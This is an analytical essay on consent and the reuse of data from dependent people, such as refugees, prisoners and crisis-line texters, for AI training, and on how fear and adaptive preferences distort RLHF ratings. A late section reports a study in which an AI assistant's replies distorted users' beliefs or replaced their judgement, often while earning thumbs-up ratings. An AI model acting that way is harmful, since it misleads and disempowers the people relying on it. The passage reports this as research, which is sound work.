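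Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees, along with 20 aid workers, lawyers, journalists and others who had watched or taken part in the registration. Of the refugees, 23 said that staff had told them to register for the Smart Card and hadn't mentioned sharing data with Myanmar. One of them looked at his receipt back at his tent and found that someone had ticked "yes" to sharing without asking him. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read. The one refugee who remembered being asked said, "I could not say no because I needed the Smart Card."

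Twenty-one of the refugees later learned that Myanmar had cleared them for return, and went into hiding in other camps because they feared Bangladesh would force them back. Bangladesh had not forced anyone back by the time of the report. UNHCR said its monitoring had found no harm to refugees from the sharing, but going into hiding seems to be a harm.

UNHCR denied wrongdoing. It said publicly that staff had asked each family a separate question about Myanmar, counselled people in their own languages, and confirmed each family's answer at least twice before taking a signature. It also said that families who refused still got the same services. UNHCR had also told Human Rights Watch that a fuller explanation might have helped in some cases, and that staff hadn't discussed specific risks with refugees before registering them.

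The interviews can't show how often staff failed to ask, because the sample wasn't typical. Of the 24 refugees Human Rights Watch interviewed, Myanmar had cleared 21. It cleared only about 42,000 of the 830,000 people on the lists, or 5%, so a random group of 24 would include one or two. But Myanmar's clearance is unlikely to have changed what staff said at the registration desk, and the refugees gave closely matching accounts. UNHCR could have strengthened its case by publishing how many families refused, but it told Human Rights Watch only that the vast majority had agreed.

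UNHCR's public messages also made the question harder to understand. In September 2018 one of its officers said on a Rohingya radio programme that the card was not linked to repatriation. The officer also said that Bangladesh would give Myanmar limited information about who people were and where they came from, but did not explain that this would help decide who could return. UNHCR's defence is that checking whether someone is eligible to return is separate from sending them back, but that distinction might not reassure a refugee deciding whether to give a thumbprint.

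Even if UNHCR's account is accurate, its procedure was weak. Staff asked an optional question at the same desk, and in the same interview, as the registration people needed to get food. UNHCR's handbook on repatriation warns against linking registration for services with registration for return, because refugees may think they have to agree to one to get the other. UNHCR replied that this rule doesn't apply to eligibility checks, but the same confusion is possible there. In *The UN's refugee data shame, and what needs to be done*, Rahman recalls warning in 2017 that refugees might believe their aid depended on giving biometric data.

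Under the ICRC's tests, sending the records to Myanmar's government was a new purpose, and an obviously dangerous one, since the refugees had fled that government. Neither the need for food nor the registration could justify it. Consent was the only remaining justification, and people in the queue were badly placed to give it. Human Rights Watch recommends that UNHCR collect data for repatriation in a separate exercise, ideally with a strict barrier between the databases. Mariam's agency could likewise ask about AI training on a different day and keep the answers hidden from the staff who hand out rations.

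### Does dropping consent give agencies a freer hand?

An obvious objection to the ICRC's approach is that if consent from dependent people is unreliable, it seems odd to let the organisation decide without them. A refugee who is asked for her consent can at least say no, even if she is nervous. Under legitimate interest, the agency weighs its own interests against hers and uses a poster to inform her of the result.

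The difference could affect many people. In the earlier example of 10,000 people, 40% would decline if the agency asked, leaving it with 6,000 people's messages. If it relies on legitimate interest instead, and objecting means finding an office and explaining yourself to an official, perhaps 2% will object. The agency then has messages from 9,800 people, including 3,800 who would have refused if asked.

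The approach also depends on organisations doing the assessments meant to replace the person's judgement. UNHCR's policy required an impact assessment before it shared data in a way that might harm refugees. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that it hadn't carried out a "full-fledged" one in Bangladesh, though it had done several risk assessments. A former senior UNHCR staff member said that such assessments generally don't happen.

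Defenders of the approach can reply that a veto is worth little to someone who would lose her food by using it. Consent may even make matters worse, because the agency can point to a signed form afterwards. UNHCR says it asked for consent in Bangladesh, and it defended sharing the data partly by saying that people had consented.

This reply is convincing about data that the agency needs to deliver food, where Mariam never had a usable veto to lose. It is much weaker about AI training, because the agency can let her refuse at almost no cost to anyone. Nothing in the ICRC's approach prevents an agency from finding another legal basis and also promising to leave out anyone who asks, without requiring a reason. An agency that has a legal basis for using people's data can still choose to let them refuse. (Refugees might also hold such a veto collectively, through representatives.)

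### The SAFE AI framework

The UK government has funded *SAFE AI*, a more specific set of rules for AI in aid work. The CDAC Network, an alliance of organisations concerned with information in crises, developed it with the Alan Turing Institute and the consultancy Humanitarian AI Advisory. In the May version, McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) write that training a model on data that people gave to receive services is "a new use, not an extension of existing consent". They call this secondary use one of the least examined risks in humanitarian AI.

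An organisation that wants to reuse people's data must tell them about the new use. Before the project goes ahead, it must also build a way for them to question, contest or withdraw from that use without penalty. An accompanying checklist in *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) includes the question of whether people would still expect and accept the reuse.

This gives Mariam more than the ICRC's right to object, since she could withdraw without being penalised. But the framework requires "fresh disclosure", not fresh consent, so an agency might comply by announcing the training and leaving out the data of anyone who complains. A right to withdraw also protects her much less once the vendor has trained on her messages, so the agency would have to leave a reasonable time between the announcement and the training.

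The framework also describes when organisations shouldn't use AI at all. One case is when a system would significantly affect people who can't refuse it or meaningfully consent, for example because they depend on aid, and the organisation can't find a way to reduce the problem. McElhinney and colleagues call the decision not to use AI in these cases "responsible refusal". It makes the organisation responsible for saying no, because the organisation is able to.

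The advice on contracts may matter most for Mariam's agency. A contract with an AI supplier should state who owns the training data and any improvements to the model, let the agency audit the system, and give affected people a way to opt out where this is technically feasible. If the supplier won't accept these terms, the agency should not sign. This is sensible because the agency has the most bargaining power before it signs, and Mariam has none at any stage. Even then, a small charity may have little power over a large AI company, so the framework encourages organisations to work together to put pressure on suppliers.

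The framework isn't binding and is explicitly not a data governance framework, so an agency still needs data protection rules. Organisations currently apply it to themselves, but its designers plan to add independent audits. According to CDAC Network's *SAFE AI* page, version 1.2 replaced the May text in August 2026.

*The governance gap in humanitarian AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and Tjalve) argues that AI already helps determine who receives aid, but the humanitarian sector has no shared system for governing those decisions. A consultancy paper for ACCORD, which handles sensitive information used in asylum decisions, describes a similar gap between practice and governance (LSE, 2026). The paper draws on documents and on interviews conducted between December 2025 and March 2026.

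### Europe may make training easier to justify

Humanitarian guidance has become stricter about training data, but EU governments want to loosen the law. On 21 October 2026 they agreed a position on GDPR changes that the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents as a simplification. A new Article 88bis would let organisations use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without asking for consent. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that AI companies often rely on legitimate interest already, but that the legality of doing so has been disputed and the new article would settle the dispute.

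It isn't law yet. The governments still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, which expects to adopt its position in February 2027. In early October, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that the camps in the Parliament were far apart and that campaign groups were attacking the proposed article as a blanket permission.

The Austrian privacy group noyb, among the plan's fiercest critics, calls it "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). It argues that companies' commercial interests would generally override people's rights, including those of people who have never been an AI company's customers. The governments added a reference to the right to object, but noyb points out that this right would apply anyway.

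Today a company that relies on legitimate interest has to show that it needs the data and that people's rights don't outweigh its interest. How much the new article would change depends on how much of this balancing test remains. The article refers to the provision that contains the test, so a regulator could still find that a refugee's rights over her messages about her child outweigh a company's interest in a better chatbot. noyb reads the article as assuming that the company's interest prevails. If courts agreed, the vendor would gain a legal basis for uses of data that the humanitarian legal bases don't cover.

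The law may still cover the messages after names are removed. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments want to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data, which covers information that someone could reasonably trace to a person. A message about a niece, a cough and a ration card might well identify Mariam to anyone who knows the camp.

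Even if European law allowed the vendor to train on the messages, the agency would still need its own justification for sharing them, and under the ICRC's tests it doesn't have one.

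## What happened when data from prisoners and people in crisis was used for AI?

The vendor in Mariam's story wants to train its model on messages she sent because she needed help. Securus Technologies has already done much the same with phone calls from American prisons. In 2023 it began building AI tools from its archive of recorded calls. It trained one model on seven years of calls from the Texas prison system. Securus and one competitor control over 80% of the US prison communications market, according to *Private Equity Backed Prison Technology Is Monetizing Children's Data* (2026), a law review article.

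### Seven years of calls from Texas

MIT Technology Review revealed Securus's project in December 2025, after interviewing the company's president, Kevin Elder. By then Securus had been piloting its tools for about a year, though it wouldn't say where. According to Scripps News, Securus says the tools can monitor conversations in real time and detect "when crimes are being thought about or contemplated". Prison officials could use them to monitor people they already suspect or to check other prisoners' calls at random.

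Prisoners and their families hear a notice that Securus records their calls, but they probably don't know that it may also train AI on the recordings. Bianca Tylek, who directs the prisoners' rights group Worth Rises, called this "coercive consent" because people in prison have no other way to communicate with their families. Most also pay for their calls. In a remark reprinted by Prison Phone Justice, Tylek said Securus is "actually charging them while collecting their data".

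Tylek is nearly right about the recording. Prisoners can write letters and some get visits, but a letter takes days and a family may live hundreds of miles away. Securus is partly responsible for this lack of choice, because it holds exclusive contracts to carry the calls. But "coercive consent" is too generous to the company when applied to the training. Callers who stay on the line after the notice have agreed to recording at most, and nobody asked them about training.

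Securus defends its tools on safety grounds. Elder said monitoring calls had helped to disrupt human trafficking and gang activity organised from inside prisons, and to catch staff who smuggled in contraband. Preventing such crimes also protects other prisoners, who are often the victims. A spokesperson said the company used the data to look for broad patterns, not to target individuals. But Securus gave MIT Technology Review no example of a crime that the new models had uncovered, so the successes it described may all have come from older kinds of monitoring.

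Even a fairly accurate model would often flag innocent people. If 10 calls in 10,000 involved planning a crime, and the model flagged 9 of them along with 1% of the harmless calls, staff would get about 109 alerts, about 100 of them false. The actual error rates could be higher or lower. The New York privacy group S.T.O.P. (2026) warns that speaker recognition can identify the wrong person and that automatic transcription is prone to errors, especially with Black and Latino men.

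Pistilli and Trevelin worry that people may help build systems that later narrow their own choices. This seemed speculative in Mariam's case, but Securus did use prisoners' calls to build a tool for policing prisoners' calls. A prison could reply that it monitors phones to prevent crime, so a better monitoring tool is much more closely related to the purpose of its phone system than a commercial chatbot is to food distribution. This is a reasonable defence of a prison that improves its own monitoring, but it is less convincing for a company developing a product to sell to other prisons.

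### A voice sample or the phone

Securus had earlier used prisoners' voices for a different purpose, and that time prisons asked the prisoners first. In 2018, a counsellor at Sing Sing prison in New York handed John Dukes a sheet of phrases and told him to repeat them into a phone or lose his phone access. Dukes didn't want to, but he had a few months left to serve and needed to contact his family. He says nobody told him what the phrases were for. The Intercept (2019), working with another news outlet, The Appeal, found that Securus's software used them to make a voice print, a computer model of features such as pitch that can identify a speaker on other calls.

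This matches the harsh version of Mariam's story, in which a person who refuses loses the service. Texas prisoners also had to enrol if they wanted to make calls. In Pinal County, Arizona, people who refused could phone only their lawyers. New York had enrolled about 92% of its nearly 50,000 prisoners. That rate is much easier to explain than the high participation in the Lebanese survey.

Whether the prisons coerced anyone in Wertheimer's sense depends on what prisoners have a right to. American courts allow prisons to restrict phone calls, so a prison may say that phone access is a privilege. A legislator asked New York's acting corrections commissioner to let people with legitimate concerns keep their phone privileges. The commissioner pointed out that they could still make unmonitored calls to their lawyers. Those calls would have been little use to Dukes, who wanted to talk to his family.

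A better argument for collecting voice prints is that prisons need to know who is calling. Some prisoners use other people's phone PINs to contact witnesses or victims, and others extort money from fellow prisoners' families. Jerome Greco, a Legal Aid lawyer who criticised the databases, accepted that monitoring could help with this. A voice print might then be a legitimate condition of using the phone, like stating the size of a family to get a ration. But New York and Texas also kept the prints of people they had released, and New York's system could track the voices of people outside who answered the calls. If a prison needs to identify callers, it should tell them so plainly instead of presenting enrolment as a choice, as the Red Cross handbook advises aid agencies to do.

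In some jails, people could not refuse to give a voice print. Securus's contract with Alachua County, Florida, provided for "a covert voice print enrollment process". In an Austin jail, some people refused to enrol or spoiled the recording, in one case by blowing into the phone. Securus sampled their voices from ordinary calls instead, according to a reporter's account in Filter. Many people in jail are awaiting trial, and The Appeal notes that authorities can keep their voice prints even if a court finds them not guilty.

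Newer systems may not need a separate enrolment step. In July 2026 a Texas company, LEO Technologies, began selling one that continuously builds and tracks voice identities. The company promises that qualified staff will review every finding, but it also invites agencies on its product page to upload any voice sample and search all conversations for a match (Stan, 2026, *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers*). Large prison phone companies now include AI monitoring by default (The Marshall Project, 2025), so a jail may get it without choosing it separately.

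US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) wants to build voice profiles of detainees from calls already in its archives. The system would also cover the people they phoned. When a vendor asked how long ICE would keep the profiles, the agency said it hadn't yet specified a period, according to *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees* (Manríquez, 2026). ICE is still gathering information from vendors and may never buy such a system. If it does, detainees will have no chance to refuse, because their voice samples will come from calls they made months or years earlier.

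### What regulators have done since

American regulators have mostly dealt with who pays for the monitoring. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) caps the price of prison calls, and in 2024 it excluded most surveillance costs when it calculated the lower end of the range for those caps. In October 2025 it reversed this, and it now counts all the security costs that phone companies reported when it sets the caps. The FCC's *Incarcerated People's Communications Services; Implementation of the Martha Wright-Reed Act* (2025) lists $569.9 million of these costs, just over half of them for recording, monitoring and voice biometrics.

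The new cap on prison calls is 11 cents a minute, so a 15-minute call can cost $1.65. Companies' security costs can include research and platform development, so prisoners and their families may be paying for models built from their own calls.

The FCC was worried that jails would stop offering calls if nobody covered these costs. One jail in Baxter County, Arkansas, stopped in March 2025. Prison Phone Justice says it has seen no evidence of any other jail doing this, though the FCC also cites a company that said it had to leave four small jails in Arizona and New Mexico. Losing the phone would be worse for most prisoners than paying for surveillance. But the FCC could have left the cost to the prisons, which buy the surveillance.

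The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, wants more of this technology. In a June 2025 statement on the American Jail Association's website, he said that delaying the lower caps could lead to wider use of safety tools with "advanced AI and machine learning". A federal appeals court upheld most of the 2024 rules in October 2026. According to UCC Media Justice, a campaign group that supported those rules, the court left security costs to a separate case about the 2025 order, with oral argument expected in 2027.

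These disputes are about prices, and winning them wouldn't let prisoners keep their calls out of training data. In February 2026, two senators introduced a bill to protect digital communications between prisoners and their lawyers (Senator Ron Wyden's office, *Wyden, Lummis Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Attorney-Client Privilege*, 2026), but it wouldn't protect prisoners' calls to their families.

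The law review article on prison technology proposes using COPPA, the federal law on children's online privacy, because the companies also collect calls and messages from prisoners' children. COPPA generally requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data online from a child under 13. That could stop a company from training on children's words without telling anyone. But if the company made consent a condition of the calls, a mother who wanted her son to talk to his father would be under the same pressure as Dukes.

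### What the rules on prisoner research require

A university team using US health department money to collect recordings of prisoners' voices would have to follow Subpart C of the federal research rules (45 CFR 46). The department adopted Subpart C in 1978 on the premise that confinement may prevent people from making a truly voluntary decision.

The study would first have to fit a permitted category. Researchers may do minimal-risk studies of incarceration, criminal behaviour or prisons as institutions. They may also study conditions that particularly affect prisoners, such as hepatitis, and practices likely to improve participants' health or well-being. Securus's project might pass as a study of criminal behaviour if the risk were minimal. But Subpart C defines minimal risk by comparison with the physical and psychological harms of daily life and routine examinations. That definition suits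 blood tests better than call monitoring, where the obvious danger is punishment.

Subpart C also forbids benefits so large, compared with ordinary prison life, that they impair a prisoner's ability to weigh the risks. A reward that looks trivial outside can fail this test because prison wages are low and comforts are few. Dukes's case was different because the prison offered him nothing new and threatened to take away something he had. The general consent rules address this by requiring researchers to tell people that refusing brings no penalty or loss of benefits "to which the subject is otherwise entitled". The choice Sing Sing gave Dukes would fail that requirement if prisoners are entitled to use the phone. If they aren't, it would be harder to say what the rule forbids.

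Parole boards must not consider whether a prisoner took part in research, and researchers must tell prisoners this in advance. But an alert from the finished model could still end up in the file that a parole board reads. This is a more realistic worry than Texas prisoners earning parole by supplying training data, which nobody has suggested happened.

Finally, the ethics board that reviews the study must include a prisoner or someone qualified to represent prisoners, and most of its other members must have no association with the prison. A prisoner on the board would probably have asked what happens to people who refuse to read out the phrases.

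### Why a company can avoid them

Subpart C applies to research that the health department conducts or supports, so it normally doesn't cover a company that develops a product with its own money. Federal rules also define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A company can say that its work was not research under this definition because it was designed to produce a tool for customers.

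Since 2018 the definition has also excluded some information gathering "by or for a criminal justice agency". The exclusion applies only if the law or a court authorises the activity and its sole purpose is criminal justice or criminal investigation. A contractor that monitors calls for a prison could easily claim this exclusion, but its claim would be less clear if it also used the calls to develop a product for other customers.

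The research rules that require permission cover identifiable private information, which includes behaviour in a setting where people can reasonably expect that nobody is recording them. Someone who has just heard a recording notice can't expect that, so the notice may help take the call outside those rules, even though it doesn't give Securus permission to train on the call.

In 2006 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, published *Ethical Considerations for Research Involving Prisoners*. The report recommended the same protections for all research with prisoners, whoever pays for it, and for research with people on probation and parole. It also recommended replacing the fixed categories of permitted research with a judgement about risks and benefits, involving prisoners in planning studies, and giving them an independent advocate inside the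 prison. The health department didn't rewrite Subpart C along these lines.

These reforms would have closed the gap over funding but not the one over what counts as research, because a company could still have said it was developing a product. To cover Securus, a rule would have to apply to anyone who uses prisoners' data to build something new, whatever they call the work.

### Finnish prisoners who label data

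Prisoners in Finland have worked on AI training data knowingly and for pay. The Verge reported in 2019 that Vainu, a start-up that collects information about businesses, was using prisoners in Helsinki and Turku to classify Finnish-language articles. A prisoner might decide whether an article containing the word for "apple" was about the technology company or the fruit. Vainu had struggled to find Finnish speakers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. It paid the prison agency roughly what it would have paid on Mechanical Turk, and the agency decided how much the prisoners received.

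In 2023 Wired described similar work for Metroc, a start-up whose software helps construction companies find new building projects. A woman in Hämeenlinna prison read short texts and answered questions about them in three-hour shifts, for €1.54 an hour.

Finnish prisoners generally have to take part in work, education or some other activity, but they can refuse data labelling and do something else, which is much easier than going without the phone. This is close to the version of Mariam's story in which she knows she can safely refuse but still depends on the same agency for everything else. Consent to the labelling is probably valid in these conditions, but whether the terms are fair is a harder question.

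Defenders of the work say that it prepares prisoners for jobs that increasingly involve computers. It also needs only a laptop, whereas a metal workshop has tools that someone could use as weapons. Lilly Irani, who studies digital labour, told The Verge that hype about AI was making an old form of exploitation look like prison reform. Sorting articles about apples seems unlikely to lead to many careers, though the same is true of a lot of prison work.

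The pay fails Wertheimer's market test even if it matches other prison jobs, because nobody outside prison in Finland would work for €1.54 an hour. Prison officials could reply that the state already houses and feeds the workers. But if a start-up pays the market price for each task and the prisoner gets much less, the prison service profits from her lack of alternatives. If the start-up also pays less than it would outside prison, it shares the blame. Either way, the remedy is to pay her more rather than ban the work, which would leave her with one fewer job to choose from.

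### People who texted a crisis line

Crisis Text Line is an American charity that offers free counselling by text message. Its software uses people's messages to give them the help they came for, by moving those who seem most likely to harm themselves to the front of the queue. In January 2022 Politico reported that the charity had also shared anonymised conversations with Loris.ai, a company it had helped create and partly owned. Loris used what it learned from the conversations to develop software for customer service staff.

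The charity said that it had removed identifying details and that people had agreed to its terms of service. At the start of each conversation, it sent a link to the terms, which ran to about 50 paragraphs. Very few people in danger of suicide will read 50 paragraphs before asking for help, and some may be in no state to understand them. So even if people agreed freely, most probably didn't give informed consent, and some may not have been competent to consent.

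Like the callers from Texas prisons, most people who texted for help can hardly have known that there was anything to refuse. In theory, anyone who disliked the terms could stop texting and go without help, just as a prisoner who disliked the voice system could go without the phone.

The charity had a respectable motive, since its share of any revenue from Loris would have helped to pay for a free service. Many of the people it had counselled might have been glad to help if asked. The charity could have asked them once the crisis had passed, as Chokshi and colleagues suggest for the parents of very sick children. It would have had to be careful, though, because a violent partner might see a follow-up text and learn that the person had asked for help.

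Within days of Politico's article, Crisis Text Line ended its data-sharing arrangement with Loris and asked the company to delete the data it had. By then Loris had had time to build what it learned into its product, so the deletion may have come too late. Brendan Carr, then an FCC commissioner, had also called on both organisations to stop. danah boyd, a technology researcher on the charity's board, said publicly that sharing the data had been wrong and that the charity hadn't shared any since early 2020.

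Publicity worked quickly here because a suicide charity depends on the trust of donors, volunteers and the people who text it. Securus sells to prisons, and the prisoners it records can't switch to another phone company. It has kept its market even though reporters exposed its voice prints in 2019 and its training on calls in 2025. Someone who tells a commercial chatbot about the same troubles may also be supplying training data, sometimes by default.

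### Records of homeless people

People who need housing can face a choice like the one at Sing Sing. In Los Angeles, a housing programme asked homeless people intimate questions about their health, drug use and experience of violence, and an algorithm used the answers to rank them for scarce housing. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks describes a consent form that allowed the programme to share their information with 168 organisations, including the police. Anyone could decline to answer, but then had little hope of getting a home through the programme.

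Los Angeles County has also used records from several of its departments to predict which residents will soon become homeless. Staff phone the people at highest risk and offer them money and other help. The county doesn't ask residents before running their records through the model, and asking first might defeat the purpose, since it doesn't know whom to call until it has made the prediction. Preventing homelessness is much closer to why people gave the county their details than selling customer service software is to why people text a crisis line. Still, residents can refuse the help but not the use of their records, because the county has already used them by the time it calls.

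## Do ratings from dependent people show what they want?

A prison that forces a man to read phrases into a phone still gets an accurate recording of his voice, but pressure can change the rating a person gives. People who collect ratings from dependent people therefore have to ask whether a rating reflects what the person thinks, as well as whether they have permission to use it.

Whether a person's consent is valid doesn't settle whether their ratings show what they want. A contractor who could quit at any time but clicks at random to finish early has given valid permission to use worthless ratings. A prisoner who must rate answers to keep his phone access may rate them honestly, but nobody has his permission to use the ratings. Mariam may give valid consent and still rate the assistant too kindly.

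A dependent person's ratings could mislead developers if she misreports her preferences to please the agency she relies on. Even sincere ratings could mislead them if she has those preferences only because years of hardship taught her to want little.

### Pleasing the provider

Suppose Mariam asks why her ration is smaller this month, and the assistant shows her two answers. Answer A thanks her for her patience and says the agency is doing its best for everyone. Answer B says her card may list one child too few and explains how to complain. She finds B more useful, but she doesn't want the agency to see her choosing the answer about complaints.

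Developers who use RLHF usually turn such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula for comparisons. If a person values A at a and B at b, the chance that she picks A is

σ(a − b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Only the difference between the values matters. Say that Mariam values A 0.5 less than B, and that her fear of offending the agency adds 1.0 to A. (These numbers are invented.)

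| | a − b | Chance that she picks A |
|---|---|---|
| Her own view | −0.5 | 38% |
| Her own view plus fear | +0.5 | 62% |

The developers see only the clicks, so they estimate the difference in reward between the two answers from how often raters pick each one. If raters like Mariam pick A 62% of the time, the best-fitting difference is the natural logarithm of 0.62/0.38, or about +0.5, while the true difference is −0.5. Because the estimate has the wrong sign, training will make soothing answers more likely and answers about complaints less likely.

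Collecting more ratings doesn't correct the error. After 100 comparisons, the developers' 95% confidence interval for the difference would be roughly 0.1 to 0.9. After 10,000, it would narrow to 0.46 to 0.54, and they would be much more confident in the wrong number. The clicks depend only on the sum of Mariam's view and her fear, so a view of −0.5 with a fear of 1.0 produces the same clicks as a view of +0.5 with no fear.

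Fear distorts the ratings less if only some raters feel it. If 30% of the raters were as frightened as Mariam and the rest shared her view without the fear, about 45% of the choices would go to A. The fitted difference would be −0.2, which has the right sign but is too close to zero. The sign would change once more than half of the raters were afraid.

Whether Mariam's politeness distorts her ratings also depends on how she is asked. If she is equally polite about everything the assistant writes, her politeness raises her ratings of answers A and B by the same amount, so it doesn't change which one she prefers. It does inflate a thumbs-up, because she is rating one answer alone. Comparisons are also distorted when she can guess which answer the agency would like her to prefer, as she easily can here.

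Someone with no ties to the agency could reveal the problem by showing the same two answers to similar people, chosen at random, who believe that the agency will never see their choices. Suppose they pick A 38% of the time. The difference between the two groups' fitted scores is then 1.0, which measures the effect of fear. A hundred comparisons from each group would probably be enough to detect this difference, so the developers would learn more from a small independent sample than from thousands of extra clicks in the agency's app.

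If the refugees doubted that the collector was independent and half their fear remained, they would pick A half the time, and the developers would underestimate the distortion.

### Answers with no preference behind them

Some ratings don't reflect any preference, even one shaped by fear. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is a neglected problem for RLHF as a whole. They start from survey research by the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that on several issues people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same question again months later. Many seem to have had no opinion and answered anyway, to cooperate or to avoid looking ignorant. Someone who needs an agency's goodwill has more reason than most to cooperate.

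Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same thing in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers. They found 44 cases in which one person gave identical answers scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 cases and had made one up on the spot in another 14. They had selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the proportions don't apply to ratings in general.

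Their most striking number comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful various prompts to an AI were. They measured each rater's inconsistency in three steps:

1. Sort the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and keep the themes in which the person scored at least five prompts.
2. Calculate how much the person's scores vary within a theme.
3. Divide this by how much they vary in random sets of the same size, drawn from everything the person scored. A result near 1 means that the theme made little difference to the scores.

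The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts as 13 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated panels of five raters, who labeled each prompt harmful or not by majority vote. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the label for 18.6% of prompts.

An appendix gives the counts behind the simulation. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels of only consistent raters flipped the labels of 17 prompts, and panels of only inconsistent raters flipped 11. If the dataset has about 150 prompts, 18.6% is close to the two counts combined, and excluding the inconsistent raters would by itself flip about 11%. Even the lower figure would matter to a company that uses such labels to decide what its model should refuse.

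But a high inconsistency score doesn't prove that someone has no opinion. A careful rater who finds one prompt about self-harm innocent and another dangerous will also give widely varying scores within that theme. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering on this measure produces better reward models.

Consistency tests would also miss Mariam's fear. They check whether a person answers the same way at different times or when the wording changes, and someone who always favours the agency would pass. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar point about a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". Filtering out inconsistent raters could even make the data worse, by keeping those who are always afraid and dropping those who sometimes say what they think.

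They also discuss the objection that better statistical models could correct for such problems, for example by giving each rater her own parameters. This might help with a rater who is merely erratic, but it can't recover Mariam's own view from her clicks on the agency's app, because no parameter can separate two quantities that always appear as a sum.

### Liking an answer that does harm

People can also sincerely approve of an answer that is bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They searched for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgement with the assistant's, or hand over decisions that ought to express the user's own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind,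 the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

To study approval, researchers had a language model classify a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of disempowerment potential, conversations classified as moderate or severe received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

The pattern changed when the text showed actual harm. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, and came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. Ratings in conversations like these were well below average. But where users had come to believe something false, ratings stayed above average, probably because they hadn't noticed.

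The ratings don't prove that people prefer disempowering answers. They covered whole conversations, and Sharma and colleagues couldn't see how the same users would have rated a different reply. Someone looking for validation may give thumbs-up freely, whatever the assistant writes. Still, if users found such answers unpleasant, the ratings ought to show it, and they don't.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (also called a reward model) trained in the Anthropic style to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to pick the best answer from increasingly large sets. Increasing the set size barely changed how often the chosen answer was disempowering. So the model didn't have the strong preference for disempowering answers that the thumbs-up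 data might suggest, but it didn't steer selection away from them either.

Neither study examined aid recipients or prisoners. Claude's ordinary users can usually switch to another assistant, and they won't lose rations for giving a thumbs-down. The studies show that ratings can misrepresent what people want even without this kind of dependence, but they don't measure how much worse dependence makes the problem. In one suggestive result, Sharma and colleagues found more disempowerment potential among users who were in distress or relied heavily on the assistant. By reliance they meant difficulty coping without the assistant, not needing food from the organisation that runs it.

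### Learning to want less

Mariam might still prefer the soothing answer to the one about complaints even if the independent collector removed all her fear. She may have good reasons, but she may also have stopped wanting something she never expected to get.

Philosophers, following Jon Elster, call this an adaptive preference. His example was the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster used the term only for unconscious changes in what people want, which he distinguished from deliberate efforts to want what one can have.

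The economist Amartya Sen worried that such preferences distort measurements of how well people live. He often cited a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal. Some widows may have been reluctant to complain to an interviewer, so their answers could reflect a wish to please as well as adaptation. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum concluded that we should judge people's lives partly by what they can do and be, such as being well nourished and educated, and not just by how satisfied they say they are.

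In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) applies Sen's point to AI that learns from people's choices. People who have had few opportunities may want less because they mistakenly believe they are entitled to no more. An AI that simply gives them what they choose would then be acting on "data that is heavily compromised".

A person can settle for less without having an adaptive preference. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) describes a teenager who would most like to be a great composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. When she learns that she lacks the talent for music, she chooses philosophy, but her preferences haven't changed. She would have an adaptive preference only if she came to prefer philosophy to music, so that she would choose it even if she could be a great composer.

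Developers can't tell from Mariam's click alone whether her preference is adaptive. She may pick the soothing answer because complaints take a whole day and never succeed. In that case she is sensibly judging that a complaint isn't worth the time, and she would want the complaint procedure if it worked. Her preference is adaptive if she picks the soothing answer because she has come to feel that people like her shouldn't ask for more, and would feel the same even if a complaint took a minute and always succeeded.

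An independent collector can't reveal adaptation, because it changes Mariam's own view instead of adding something to it. If hardship has moved the difference between A and B from −0.5 to +0.5, she picks A 62% of the time whoever asks. The two samples match, so the developers may wrongly conclude that there is no problem.

One response is to train AI on the preferences people would have if they were rational and well informed. Gabriel notes that developers would then have to apply a "corrective lens" to the choices they observe. In Mariam's case, the people making those corrections would work for the agency or the company.

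### When injustice shapes a preference

Many of our preferences adapt to what we can get, and this usually does no harm. Enoch tries to explain when it does harm. One of his central cases is a woman in a patriarchal community who eats too little so that her husband and sons can have more than they need, and sincerely prefers this.

Enoch separates two values that people call autonomy. A person has sovereignty over a decision if she gets the final say. She has what he calls nonalienation if her life follows her own deep commitments. The woman who starves herself makes her own decision, so she has sovereignty. Enoch thinks the problem is whether the commitment is really hers, and he considers three ways of telling.

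- **Inner conflict.** Perhaps her preference isn't hers because part of her rejects it. But she may endorse it completely, which seems to make the case worse.
- **What she prefers.** Perhaps nobody could autonomously prefer to go hungry. But a woman in an equal society might make the same sacrifice out of love, and unjust methods could also give someone an admirable preference.
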